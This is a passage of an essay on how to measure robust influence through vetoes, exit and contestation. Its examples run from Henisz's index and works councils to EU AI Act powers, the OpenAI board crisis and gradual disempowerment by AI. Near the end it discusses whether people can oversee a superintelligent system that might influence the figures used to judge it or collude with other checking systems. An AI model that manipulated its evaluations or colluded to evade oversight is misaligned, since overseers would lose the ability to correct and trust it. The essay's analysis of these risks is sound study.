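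In the earlier example, the default is 0, the power-holder wants 1 and the veto-holder wants 0.3, so the outcome is 0.6. If someone who wants 0.5 gets a second veto, he will accept anything up to 1, and the outcome stays at 0.6. If the second veto goes instead to someone who wants 0.1, she will accept nothing above 0.2, and the outcome falls to 0.2.

To prove this, suppose the two players at the ends of the range both prefer some new policy to the default. Their ideals must then both be on the new policy's side of the midpoint between the two options. Anyone whose ideal lies between theirs is also on that side, and so prefers the new policy too. With more than one dimension, the same argument holds with a line or plane halfway between the options instead of a midpoint.

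Under this rule, simply counting vetoes can mislead. A French president can refuse to sign government decrees, but this hardly matters when he belongs to the parliamentary majority. Hidden vetoes also complicate the count. The political scientist David Mayhew found that the United States passed about as many important laws when one party controlled the government as when control was divided, which seems to count against the theory that veto players with very different preferences block change. Tsebelis answers that a large enough minority of senators can block a bill by refusing to end debate, so the minority party nearly always had a veto, even when the other party controlled the government. His explanation is plausible, but he offered it after the result was known.

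The absorption rule is a limited guide to robust influence because it takes everyone's preferences as they are today. Suppose that the power-holder and the veto-holder both want 0.4 and the default is 0.3, so the veto is redundant. If someone who wants 1 then replaces the power-holder, the same veto-holder will accept nothing above 0.5, and only her veto will keep policy from going higher. A redundant veto may therefore be worth having in case power changes hands, as long as the new power-holder can't choose who holds it.

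### Henisz's index of political constraints

A widely used index for comparing countries comes from Witold Henisz of the Wharton School. It measures how far other bodies constrain a government's ability to change policy, because investors want to know how easily the policy could change after they have built a power station. Henisz (2000) used an early version in *The Institutional Environment for Economic Growth* to study why some economies grow faster than others.

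The *POLCON_2005 Codebook* (Henisz, 2015) describes a score that starts from the number of branches with a veto, out of the executive and up to two legislative chambers. It assumes that each branch's ideal policy and the status quo fall at random on a line from 0 to 1. The score is 1 minus the range of policies that every branch would prefer to the status quo.

An executive with no legislature to check it can always get what it wants, so the score is 0. With one chamber, Henisz places the executive, the chamber and the status quo at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 along a line, in each of the six possible orders. In two of these, the status quo lies between the executive and the chamber, so they can't agree on any change and the score is 1. In the other four, they can agree on changes across about 1/2 of the line, and the score is 1/2. The average is 2/3. A second chamber raises it to 4/5, so each extra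 veto adds less than the one before.

Henisz then adjusts the score for preferences. If the executive's party holds every seat in the chamber, the score drops from 2/3 to 0, much as the absorption rule would suggest. Between these extremes, he uses the chance that two randomly chosen legislators belong to different parties. Division makes a majority harder for its own executive to manage but an opposition easier to get around.

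| Who controls the chamber | 25% chance that two legislators differ in party | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| The executive's party | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| The opposition | 1/2 | 1/6 |

His reason is that "neither the Constitutional existence of veto power nor its prior exercise" establishes that anyone is threatening a veto now, which rules out both of Morriss's fallacies.

This makes the index better than a count of formal positions, but it also ties the score to whoever is in office. *The ESG Initiative presents an update to the POLCON dataset*, from the Wharton School, covers changes between 2016 and 2021. The Philippines' score fell by 0.73 after Rodrigo Duterte won the presidency, and Gambia's rose by 0.76 after Adama Barrow replaced Yahya Jammeh. The update links the Philippine fall to Duterte's disregard for human rights and democratic institutions. But the formula uses only which bodies have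 effective vetoes and which parties control them, so the fall must reflect a change in one or both. Although the Philippines kept the same constitution throughout, its 2015 score was a very poor guide to how tightly the next president would be bound.

The index also omits who makes the proposals, which the agenda-setter model suggests matters about as much as who can block them. This version leaves out courts for lack of data. Henisz acknowledges both gaps.

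### Four tests of whether a veto is enforceable

Preferences aside, a veto has to work when the power-holder would rather it didn't. Four questions help to establish this.

Whether a veto works without goodwill depends partly on who can trigger it. Swiss citizens can force a vote on a new law by collecting enough signatures, whether or not the government wants one. When only a regulator or a minister can block a decision, the people affected depend on that official's goodwill instead of the power-holder's. That may be an improvement if the two are unlikely to turn hostile at the same time.

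A veto also gives less independent influence if the power-holder can remove or replace the veto-holder. Argentine presidents who disliked the Supreme Court appointed new justices, and most of the OpenAI directors who dismissed the company's chief executive in 2023 lost their seats within days. A fixed term offers some protection, but only if the power-holder can't also enlarge the body, cut its budget or leave its seats empty.

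A power-holder may also avoid a veto by putting the decision in a form the veto doesn't cover. Tsebelis describes how France's right-wing majority tried to pass measures as government decrees while the Socialist François Mitterrand was president. Mitterrand refused to sign them, so the majority introduced the same measures as bills in parliament, where he had no veto. His refusal blocked the decrees but changed little beyond the procedure.

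Finally, someone has to stop a power-holder that ignores the veto. Otherwise, the veto works only if the power-holder chooses to respect it. A court order may be enough if officials, banks or suppliers will obey the court rather than the power-holder.

Only the last of these is hard to check in advance. An observer can answer the others mostly from statutes and appointment records, though the relabelling test takes some imagination, because it means looking for how a clever lawyer would get around the veto.

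### Vetoes in the hands of masters

People can use a veto to keep a default that protects their position. For decades, southern senators used the filibuster to block civil-rights bills. On the line from 0 to 1, the default was at 1, where they wanted it, and they could stop anyone from moving it.

Tsebelis declines to say whether stability is good, because the answer depends on whether you like the status quo. Leech uses the example of farmers along a stream to illustrate another problem, which follows from Coleman's work. Any farmer can pollute the stream without asking the others, but stopping the pollution takes a collective decision. Every veto over that decision helps polluters and leaves people downstream more exposed to them.

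Republicans can reply that they value vetoes only as a way to control the power some people hold over others, and that a master who blocks abolition is using that kind of power. Pettit's claim that nobody may have more than an equal share of control over the state supports this reply. A veto over changes to their own leases protects tenants from a landlord, but a veto over any change to housing law gives landlords control over everyone else.

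The reply is sound, but it doesn't settle what a constitution-writer should do, because the same rule often protects both kinds of people. A supermajority requirement that shields a persecuted minority this decade may shield its persecutors in the next. Anyone measuring influence should therefore ask how each group fares if nothing changes. A veto is evidence of protection for people who have something to lose from change. People who already live under someone's uncontrolled power need to be able to start a change, so the relevant measure for them is Coleman's other index, the power to initiate.

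### Who can stop an AI system

Several laws and promises are supposed to give somebody the power to stop an AI system. They differ first in their default, which is what happens if nobody acts.

| Power | If nobody acts | Who can use it | Can the company remove the holder? | Way around it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German works council's say over monitoring technology | The system stays off | Elected employees | No | Tools whose data the employer can't see | Labour courts |
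| European Commission's power to restrict general-purpose models | The model stays available | The Commission | No | Using a model only in-house | Fines and EU courts |
| Anthropic's former pledge to pause | Development continues | Anthropic | It is the holder | Changing the policy | Nobody outside |
| White House accord | Development continues | The companies | They are the holders | Walking away | Nobody, in law |

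German employees in all but the smallest workplaces can elect a works council. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German courts have read this to cover most software that records what its users do. An employer that goes ahead anyway risks an injunction. Employers also can't easily dismiss council members, who have special protection while they serve.

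If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides for them. The council therefore can't keep a system out forever, and when it refuses an offer, it gets whatever the board chooses instead of no system. In the earlier example, where refusal meant no system, at 0, the employer could push the council to 0.6. If both sides expect the board to choose 0.5, the council can hold out for 0.5. If they expect 0.8, the council is worse off than with a plain veto.

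The Hamburg Labour Court ruled on the limits of this right in January 2024. A company had allowed its staff to use ChatGPT for work, through a web browser and their own private accounts, and had published guidelines for using it. The works council for the corporate group asked the court to make the company block the tool, and the court refused. It held that the employer couldn't see anything OpenAI recorded about the users, so the employer wasn't using ChatGPT to monitor them. It also held that the guidelines concerned how people did their work, which the employer may decide alone.

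This was an urgent application before a court of first instance, so it doesn't settle the law. An employer that bought company accounts and could read the logs would probably need the council's agreement. The company may not have chosen private accounts to avoid the council, but the arrangement had that effect. The case also shows that a strong veto can fail to cover what people are worried about. This one covers surveillance. If an employee fears that ChatGPT will make her job worse or replace her, the council can ask for information and consultation but usually has no veto.

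The European Commission's veto is newer and covers far more people. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). No provider can dismiss the Commission, and the fines are large enough to matter. The rules cover models placed on the market, so they may not apply to models that a company uses only internally.

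The weak point in the Commission's power is that the AI Act doesn't make providers wait for approval before they release a model. The Commission therefore has to notice a problem, build a case and act while people are already using the model. That takes staff, and the evaluation unit had 36 just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Unlike a works council, which can protect employees by doing nothing, the Commission has to act to stop a provider from getting what it wants.

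So far the Commission has requested information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first formal requests to 29 August 2026, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. One set, sent to some of the most advanced developers, covered safety, security and outside evaluations. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. Neither account describes an order restricting a model. The absence of such an order is weak evidence either way, as it is when a court hears few cases.

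People affected by a general-purpose model can press the Commission to impose the restriction, but the Commission decides whether to do so. Other parts of the same law give them more power. A ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images took effect on 2 December 2026, and The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that individuals can enforce it by complaining to the authorities or going directly to court. Someone whose picture an app has misused can therefore take its maker to court even if the regulator is busy or unwilling to act.

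Voluntary commitments fail the tests more simply, because the company that makes them can also drop them. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

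A careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a careless one, which is a serious argument for the change. But Anthropic decided whether to accept that argument, and nobody outside the company could veto the decision. The old pledge was still evidence of the company's disposition, and breaking it openly would have done some damage to its reputation.

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". An auditor who finds a dangerous system can't keep it switched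 off, but can embarrass its developer, which has some effect as long as the developer cares about embarrassment.

A company could bind itself, as Pettit's impulsive traveller does with his passport, by signing a contract under which its data-centre supplier will not run the next large training job until an independent auditor approves. The contract would require a long notice period for cancellation. The auditor could then block the job by withholding approval, and a new chief executive with worse intentions would have to wait out the notice period before starting it without approval.

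## What contestation, exit and veto all depend on

The contract with the data-centre supplier works only if the supplier's engineers would refuse to start the job without the auditor's approval. If the chief executive could start it herself, or find another supplier the same day, she would have little reason to wait for that approval.

Contestation, exit and veto can change what an unwilling power-holder does only if somebody can withhold something it needs. The people relying on these mechanisms must also understand their situation well enough to use them.

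Suppose a court orders a minister to release a journalist, and the minister tells the prison governor to keep the journalist locked up. The judges can't open the cell themselves, so the outcome depends on whether the governor and guards obey the court or the minister, and on whether the minister could replace them if they sided with the court. A guard who defies the minister alone will probably lose his job, but if most of the guards do, the minister can't run the prison. A public ruling helps because every guard learns at the same time that the minister's order is unlawful, and knows that the others have learned it too.

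When people leave, an employer loses work and a company loses revenue. As in the exit game, the threat to leave has no force if the power-holder has little to lose (a low *L*). Someone who leaves still gets her alternative, but only if nobody stops her. For 28 years, border guards kept East Berliners from a better alternative within walking distance.

A veto works only if people treat it as final. Legally, a British monarch can still refuse assent to a bill that Parliament has passed. None has done so since 1708, and if one tried today, officials and judges would probably side with Parliament. Parliament took most of the Crown's power by fighting one king and driving out another, but it left much of the legal wording unchanged.

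### Governments that live on oil

If governments listen to people because they need them, a government with its own source of money should listen less. Political scientists call a state that is funded mainly by outside income, such as oil revenue, a rentier state. Its ruler can keep taxes low and still pay for patronage, so citizens have less reason to demand a say and less to withhold if they don't get one. Many studies have found that authoritarian countries with more oil are less likely to become democratic.

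Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that these studies could not show that oil was the cause, because the studies covered fairly short periods and compared countries that differed in many ways besides oil. Haber and Menaldo gathered data going back to 1800, allowed for lasting differences between countries, and found no tendency for oil to hold back democracy. They judged that 45 of the 53 countries that relied on natural resources had either benefited or come to no harm.

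Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. Before 1918, no country produced $100 of oil per person in a year (in 2007 dollars), and only four did in 1949. Until the late 1960s, a handful of large international companies kept most of the profits from oil outside the West. In the 1970s, the governments of oil-producing countries seized those profits by nationalising the companies' assets or renegotiating their contracts.

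Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries producing at least $500 of oil per person as oil producers, the gap was fivefold. They also explain that the count of 53 countries alone can't show that oil did no harm, because most of those countries became more democratic but countries without oil made much more progress.

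The timing makes this fairly good evidence about dependence. Some of these countries had produced oil for decades, but oil production became associated with lasting authoritarian rule only after their governments began receiving the money. The result holds with any dividing year from 1982 to 1990. But six of the eleven countries that were significant producers from 1960 onwards lie on the Persian Gulf. Anything else that changed in that region around 1980 could be mistaken for an effect of oil, and controlling for lasting differences between countries doesn't rule that out.

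A ruler who spends oil money on patronage still needs the people who receive it, such as soldiers and clerks, to do their jobs.

### Five days at OpenAI

In 2023 OpenAI depended heavily on its workers. The non-profit board that controlled the company had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, and on Friday 17 November it dismissed Sam Altman. On Sunday Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, offered jobs to Altman and any employee who wanted to follow him.

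By Monday morning, about 500 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and reversed their decision. The number had passed 700 by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*, and reached 747 out of 770 by the end of the day, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped dismiss Altman and had since apologised.

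The board held out at first. It had already appointed a new interim chief executive and was willing to see whether people would really leave. Late on Tuesday, less than five days after the dismissal, the company announced that Altman would return. Only one of the four remaining directors kept a seat.

The board's legal powers hadn't changed in that time, but the board couldn't run the company without staff, and the staff had somewhere else to go. The letter probably grew so quickly partly because each new signature made signing less risky and meant that anyone who stayed might be left with less of a company.

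Goodwill can't explain the result, just as it can't when a court reverses a decision, but it is harder to say how much of the influence belonged to the staff. Investors were also considering legal action, and Microsoft supplied OpenAI's hardware and had pledged as much as $13 billion. Nobody found out how many of the 747 employees who threatened to leave would have done so.

The lesson is gloomier for anyone who had been relying on the board to restrain the chief executive. The directors had the formal authority to remove him, but the staff, the investors and Microsoft needed little from them.

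### If the work no longer needs people

If software could have done the work of those 770 people, the directors could have let the 747 who signed the letter go.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that AI could produce this situation across whole societies. People influence governments and markets deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also do so without trying, because states and economies can't run without human work and because companies cater to people who have wages to spend. Kulveit and colleagues think this unplanned influence matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

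States depend on their citizens for taxes, security forces and the running of the legal system. A government that taxes wages does better when its people are educated and productive, but one that taxed the profits from AI would lose little by neglecting them. A government whose soldiers come from the population also can't treat that population too badly, because some soldiers may refuse to obey. Automated weapons and surveillance would weaken this limit. Officials and judges use discretion when they apply the law, so replacing them with software would leave fewer people able to refuse. AI could therefore make governments even less dependent on their citizens than oil has.

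People can lose this kind of influence without anyone repealing a right. For example, a claims handler at an insurance company might ask for a shorter week, which would cost her employer £4,000 a year. She has an equally good offer from another insurer, and replacing her would cost £15,000, so the employer agrees. A few years later, software does most of the work, and replacing a claims handler would cost only £1,000. A colleague with the same contract, the same notice period and an equally good outside offer makes the same request. The employer refuses, the colleague leaves, and the employer is £3,000 better off than if it had agreed.

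An index of exit rights would show no change. The outside offer would probably disappear too, because other insurers can buy the same software. When a whole industry depends less on its workers, their threat to leave matters less to their employer and is also less credible, because they have fewer jobs to go to.

Kulveit and colleagues propose several ways to track such changes. Their economic measures include labour's share of national income, AI's share measured separately, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much those systems spend without supervision. For culture, they would compare how much widely consumed content comes from people and how much from AI. For politics, they suggest tracking how complex legislation becomes, how far legal processes and security forces rely on AI, and whether democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes.

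These are useful to know, but some would give a late or misleading warning. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues use as an illustration, wages rise for most of the time that AI is taking over tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Labour's share of income also measures what people earn, which can differ greatly from what would happen if they stopped working. Air traffic controllers earn a tiny part of national income but can close a country's airspace by stopping work. A better measure of dependence would be how much a power-holder would lose if a particular group stopped work for a month, and how quickly the group could be replaced.

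In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he presents as very rough notes, the researcher Tom Davidson agrees that cultures have so far had to keep people economically productive, and that this constraint would disappear if AI made human labour obsolete. But he thinks the convincing versions of the argument also require either that AI systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend or that a few people gain power over the rest. Otherwise, people could live on investments that AI managed for them, and governments could tax AI companies and share out the money.

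This objection has some force against the idea that humanity as a whole would lose power to AI, but it mostly doesn't address the worry about goodwill. If a few people own the systems that do the work, everyone else depends on what those few want. Investments also give less protection than they seem to. Someone who loses her savings but can still work has a way to recover, whereas someone with no other income depends entirely on whoever enforces her property rights.

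Davidson also doubts that the people leading governments and AI companies would fail to notice what was happening. Kulveit and colleagues answer that competition would leave these leaders little choice, because those who insisted on keeping people involved would fall behind. This argument is plausible for companies in a crowded market, but less so for a government with no close rival.

Retired people do little paid work, yet many democratic governments treat them well because they vote, so influence can outlast economic usefulness. But votes decide who governs only because officials count them honestly and soldiers accept the result. Retired people's influence therefore depends on other people's ability to refuse orders to rig or overturn an election.

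### Knowing when to use an override

People who can refuse orders must still recognise a bad one. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that political theory has always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. This similarity lets citizens understand the reasons officials give, notice abuses and contest them.

Rost then imagines a superintelligent AI system with legal authority over one limited matter, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. People keep the right to suspend or dissolve the system, but he concludes that this right is not enough if they lack the practical ability to use it.

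An invented example shows how much that ability matters. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them harmful, and its overseers have time to cancel 100. Cancelling a harmful decision gains 5 points, and cancelling a good one loses 1.

| What the overseers do | Harmful decisions cancelled | Good decisions cancelled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose with some skill | 40 | 60 | 140 |
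| Choose at random | 5 | 95 | −70 |
| Cancel nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Overseers who can't tell good decisions from bad ones do best by never using the override. From the lack of overrides, an outside observer couldn't tell whether the system was harmless or its overseers had given up, just as it is hard to tell why a court hears few cases.

People need time as well as skill to control a system. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, say that control requires sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening, with enough capacity to overcome obstacles. That capacity includes time to react. A committee that meets once a month can't control a system that acts within minutes, however skilled its members are. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, sees a similar problem in regulating technology companies, which individual states struggle to hold accountable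 because they innovate quickly and operate across many countries.

Laypeople do restrain experts in some areas. Few legislators could set interest rates, but with help from staff economists they can see whether a central bank is meeting its inflation target. They can question its leaders in public, replace them when their terms end, and change the bank's mandate. So overseers can sometimes judge an expert's results without following the reasoning, as long as they have a clear standard and figures that the expert can't manipulate.

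Rost also discusses COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider its scores when sentencing, but required warnings about the program's limitations and didn't let the scores decide a sentence. Although the developer kept the program's workings secret, journalists found large racial disparities in its predictions, and researchers found that it did no better than untrained volunteers who had very little information. These outsiders could judge the program but had no power over whether courts used it.

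In one European Union case, a check had political support behind it. National parliaments can object that a proposed EU law deals with something countries should handle themselves. If the objections reach a third of the available votes within eight weeks, the European Commission must review the proposal but can then keep it. This first happened in 2012, when twelve parliaments objected to a proposal on the right to collective action, which includes strikes. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said this was because it lacked support in the Council, where national governments vote on EU laws. If that was the real reason, the parliaments' objections mattered less than the Commission's need for those governments' votes.

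On this evidence, Rost's condition is real but easier to meet than it first appears, as long as people can see results and judge them independently. In the last two cases, the critics understood enough to object but mostly lacked the power to insist. We can't infer much from these cases about a superintelligent system, though, because it might influence the figures people use to judge it, or be the only one able to tell whether those figures still measure what people care about.

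Rost considers the objection that he assumes his conclusion by imagining a system that people can't understand and then applying theories that require understanding. He replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. This shows that the tests can distinguish between institutions, but not that any superintelligent system could pass them. His most practical suggestion is to have several systems check one another so that people can compare their answers, although this would help little if the systems made the same mistakes or worked together.

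### How the features affect one another

In human institutions, one check can often make up for the lack of another. A central bank may be secretive, for example, but still answer to legislators who can replace its leaders. Rost argues that such checks would fail together against a system far more capable than its overseers, because each check requires people to judge how well the system is doing.

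Falling dependence could have the same effect on contestation, exit and veto. Suppose each has a 70% chance of surviving under a hostile ruler. If each survives or fails independently of the others, there is a 97% chance that at least one survives. But a veto often needs a court order to back it, and both the court order and the freedom to leave may depend on police officers refusing the ruler's commands. If all three depend on the same officers, the chance that any survives is only 70%.

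Strengthening one feature can also create a new dependence. Taylor wants a basic income so that people can afford to leave a bad employer or a violent spouse. Kulveit and colleagues warn that governments that pay people out of AI-generated wealth gain economic leverage over citizens while needing less from them. A basic income could then protect people from employers while leaving them more exposed to a hostile government.

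Exit and voice can help or harm each other. At OpenAI, the staff's complaint had force because they threatened to leave, and it helped that they made the threat together while nearly all of them still worked there. If the fifty most senior people had moved to Microsoft on Sunday night, the remaining staff might have written a weaker letter, or had nobody to organise one.

A hypothetical school illustrates Hirschman's worry about parents leaving state schools. Suppose ten of its 100 families know how to pursue a complaint, and each has an independent 20% chance of getting a particular fault fixed. The chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. If seven of the ten move their children elsewhere, that chance falls to 49%, although the school has lost only 7% of its families.

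The remaining families may still gain if the school's funding follows its pupils, because seven departures may get the head teacher's attention faster than any complaint would. If the budget is fixed, she may be glad to see those families go.

East Germany's rulers seem to have understood that losing critics was different from losing workers. They had built a wall to keep workers in, but when the dissident singer Wolf Biermann toured West Germany in 1976, they stripped him of his citizenship so that he couldn't come back.

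## Scoring the three features

East Germany's 1949 constitution gave every citizen the right to emigrate, though it allowed the legislature to restrict that right. The government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, but the article stayed in force until a new constitution replaced the old one in 1968. A researcher who scored exit by reading the constitution would have recorded that citizens could leave during the Wall's first seven years.

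Comparing contestation, exit and veto across many countries, companies or regulators requires turning them into numbers. Researchers do this by coding legal texts, asking experts how things work in practice, or counting what people and governments do.

### Coding legal texts

To code a constitution, a researcher records which provisions from a list it contains. Chilton and Versteeg, in *Using Large-N Data to Examine the Effect of Constitutional Rights*, describe how Versteeg did this by hand for every national constitution in force in 1946 and for every later amendment or replacement. Their dataset covers 194 countries up to 2016. Between 1946 and 2016, the number of rights in a constitution rose from 4 to 24 at the 10th percentile and from 38 to 62 at the 90th.

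Anyone can check such de jure scores against the text, and a president's charm can't improve them. But the government's actions may have little to do with the text.

In *Sham Constitutions* (2013), David Law and Mila Versteeg compared what constitutions promised with how governments behaved. They called a constitution strong if it promised a lot and the government delivered, and a sham if it promised a lot and the government didn't. A weak constitution promised little and its government delivered little, while a modest one promised less than people got. According to I-CONnect's *Constitutional Text and Political Reality in China*, their lists put China among the 25 worst shams in 1986 and among the 25 weakest constitutions by 2006. The change of label doesn't show that anyone in China was better protected, because people living under a weak constitution also get little.

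Levinson (2011) asks why an institution that protects a promise should be any more stable than the promise itself. A government willing to break its promise of free speech may be just as willing to ignore the court that enforces it. Levinson thinks courts and constitutions can nevertheless become entrenched, and he tries to explain how. A coder who records only that the court exists cannot tell whether it has become entrenched.

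### Rights that create their own defenders

Some written rights seem to go with better treatment. Chilton and Versteeg (2016), in *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?*, tested six political rights. They expected rights that organisations exercise, such as the right to unionise or to form a political party, to work better than rights that people exercise individually, because an organisation has both a reason and the means to defend its right.

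Countries that adopt a right might have treated people better than other countries even without it. To reduce this problem, Chilton and Versteeg used constitutions since 1946 to estimate how inclined each country was to adopt rights in each year. They then compared countries about equally likely to have a particular right in their constitution. Only the organisational rights were associated with better protection in practice.

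In later work on unions, Chilton and Versteeg looked at the five years before and after a country adopted the right to unionise. Workers' rights in practice improved in these countries, but gradually declined over the same periods in countries that made no such change. The difference remained statistically significant after they controlled for other influences, though they say regressions of this kind can't establish cause. A government that is becoming friendlier to unions might both amend the constitution and stop harassing organisers.

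If the right did help, dependence may be the reason. A union can call a strike, so a government that breaks its promise to unions has something to lose, whereas a person with a right to free speech may have nobody to defend it with her. In a post on the law blog Summary, Judgment, the same researchers argue that organised groups can use constitutional rights even in countries without independent courts, when the government wants to appear to follow the rules.

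The number of rights in a constitution is a much worse guide. Chilton and Versteeg (2025), in *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation*, compared the number of rights in up to 198 countries' constitutions with a score for how well governments respected human rights between 1946 and 2018. Moving from the 10th percentile to the 90th in the number of rights was associated with a human rights score about half a standard deviation lower. They also followed 96 new constitutions. After adoption, the quarter with the most rights had scores about a third of a standard deviation lower than the rest.

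Part of the first result may just reflect the countries' ages. Summary, Judgment's *Three Trends in Constitutional Rights Protection* explains that young countries tend to have long lists of rights, and are unlikely to catch up with old democracies that have short lists and good records, even if the new rights help. The comparison of new constitutions is better evidence because it looks at changes within countries, but it still can't rule out that governments with bad intentions like long lists.

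### Asking experts

The V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) project at the University of Gothenburg produces de facto scores by asking experts on each country what happens in practice. Two of its indices come close to measuring contestation and veto.

Its index of judicial constraints combines five questions. Experts say whether members of the executive respect the constitution, and how often the government complies with important rulings it disagrees with, from the high court and from other courts. They also say how often the high court and other judges merely do what the government wants in cases it cares about. The index of legislative constraints combines four questions: whether the legislature questions officials, whether it would investigate wrongdoing by the executive, whether other bodies would do so, and whether opposition parties can exercise oversight against the governing party's wishes.

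Some of these questions measure conduct that may depend on goodwill. A president who respects the constitution because she believes in it raises the judicial index, although the next president may not share her belief. But V-Dem also asks how likely the legislature would be to investigate and reach an unfavourable conclusion if the executive did something illegal or unethical. This question is about robust influence, and experts can answer it even when the president has done nothing wrong. They have to guess, though, and a long period of good behaviour may make their guesses too optimistic.

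Experts disagree, sometimes because they see the country differently and sometimes because they use the scale differently. V-Dem's statistical model tries to separate the two. Let *z* be the true level of whatever the question asks about. The model assumes that the chance of rater *r* choosing category *k* or lower is

$$P(\text{rating} \le k) = \Phi(\tau_{r,k} - \beta_r z)$$

Here *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution, *τ<sub>r,k</sub>* is the point where the rater moves from category *k* to the next category up, and *β<sub>r</sub>* is how reliably the rater's answers follow the true level.

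Suppose a government's compliance with its courts has a true level of 0.5, and two raters both have a reliability of 1. One rater's threshold for answering "usually" is 0 and the other's is 1. The first then has a 69% chance of answering "usually" or better, and the second has a 31% chance. They will often give different answers even though they know the same facts.

To estimate each rater's thresholds, V-Dem has some experts rate several countries and asks experts to rate short descriptions of imaginary ones. If a rater who scores a real country more strictly than others is also stricter about the imaginary ones, the model adjusts for this. It also gives less weight to raters whose answers seem unreliable. V-Dem publishes a range of plausible values with each estimate.

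The model deals well with one strict expert among several lenient ones, but less well with all of them changing together, because it assumes each rater's thresholds stay the same from year to year. If experts everywhere became stricter in 2016, the scores would fall as though governments had become worse.

### Scores that record what rulers chose

Edward Glaeser, Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer made a more basic objection to such scores in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (2004). Economists had been using scores for the risk of expropriation, the effectiveness of government and the limits on the executive to show that good institutions make countries rich. The four replied that an institution is supposed to be a lasting constraint, but these scores mostly recorded what governments had recently done.

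Their examples were dictatorships that scored well. Property was safe in Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew, but largely because Lee chose to protect it. Even the Soviet Union got a good score for expropriation risk in the 1980s. A dictator who chooses to leave investors alone can earn the same score as a government whose courts would stop it from seizing their property. Scores for limits on the executive had a related weakness, because they could rise sharply after an election and fall sharply after a coup.

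For anyone interested in robust influence, this is close to a fatal objection. It is the exercise fallacy in numerical form.

One reply is that legal texts are no better. Glaeser and his co-authors also found that written constitutional rules, such as those on judicial review and judges' tenure, had little relation to the popular scores or to growth. They took this as a reason to doubt that institutions drive growth. But Law and Versteeg's sham constitutions suggest another explanation, that many written rules constrain nobody. A rule can't protect investors if no official follows it, so researchers can't measure constraints without looking at practice.

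A second reply is that better questions can remove some of the effect of goodwill. One such question is whether a government complies with rulings it disagrees with. Shared preferences can't explain that compliance, although principle still might. Questions about what would happen after misconduct remove more of the effect, but experts have to imagine the answers.

The objection also matters less for some purposes than for others. An investor who expects to recover her money within three years may not care whether a dictator is restrained or merely sensible, provided he is healthy enough to stay in power that long. Someone who wants to know whether people depend on his good sense needs a score that distinguishes the two.

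### Counting what happens

Counting events reduces the effect of experts' moods on scores. Democratic Erosion (2025), an academic consortium, recommends tracking specific events, such as protests in defence of democracy or a chief executive's public statements attacking it. Contestation, exit and veto can be scored in the same way, by counting overturned decisions, customers who switch and blocked bills.

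Someone still has to record the events, which is easier in a country with a free press. A government that jails reporters may therefore appear to commit fewer abuses than one that lets them work. The number of protests is ambiguous too, as East Germany's quiet years showed.

Counts and expert ratings can also disagree about the direction of change. Little and Meng (2023) started a dispute about this in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*. Most evidence of a global decline in democracy had come from experts' judgements. When Little and Meng looked instead at objective indicators, such as how well incumbents did in elections, they found little sign of one over the previous decade.

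Little and Meng considered two explanations. Experts might have become more pessimistic, perhaps because so many people around them were talking about democratic decline. Or leaders might have moved to subtler methods that the objective indicators miss. Little and Meng can't rule out a serious decline that only human judgement can detect, but they don't think the existing evidence justifies believing in one.

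Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, who work on V-Dem, ran several tests for growing pessimism among its experts and found no evidence of it. They also think the contrast between objective and subjective measures is overblown, because somebody has to make judgements before anything can be counted. A coder who records whether an election had competing parties, for example, must decide how to classify an election if the strongest opposition candidate is in prison.

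*Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* looked for bias among experts on American democracy. Those who had coded for V-Dem were no more pessimistic than the others, and neither were those who discussed the subject on Twitter. This is reassuring about V-Dem's choice of experts, but it is only an indirect test, because coders and non-coders would still have agreed if political scientists as a whole had become more pessimistic.

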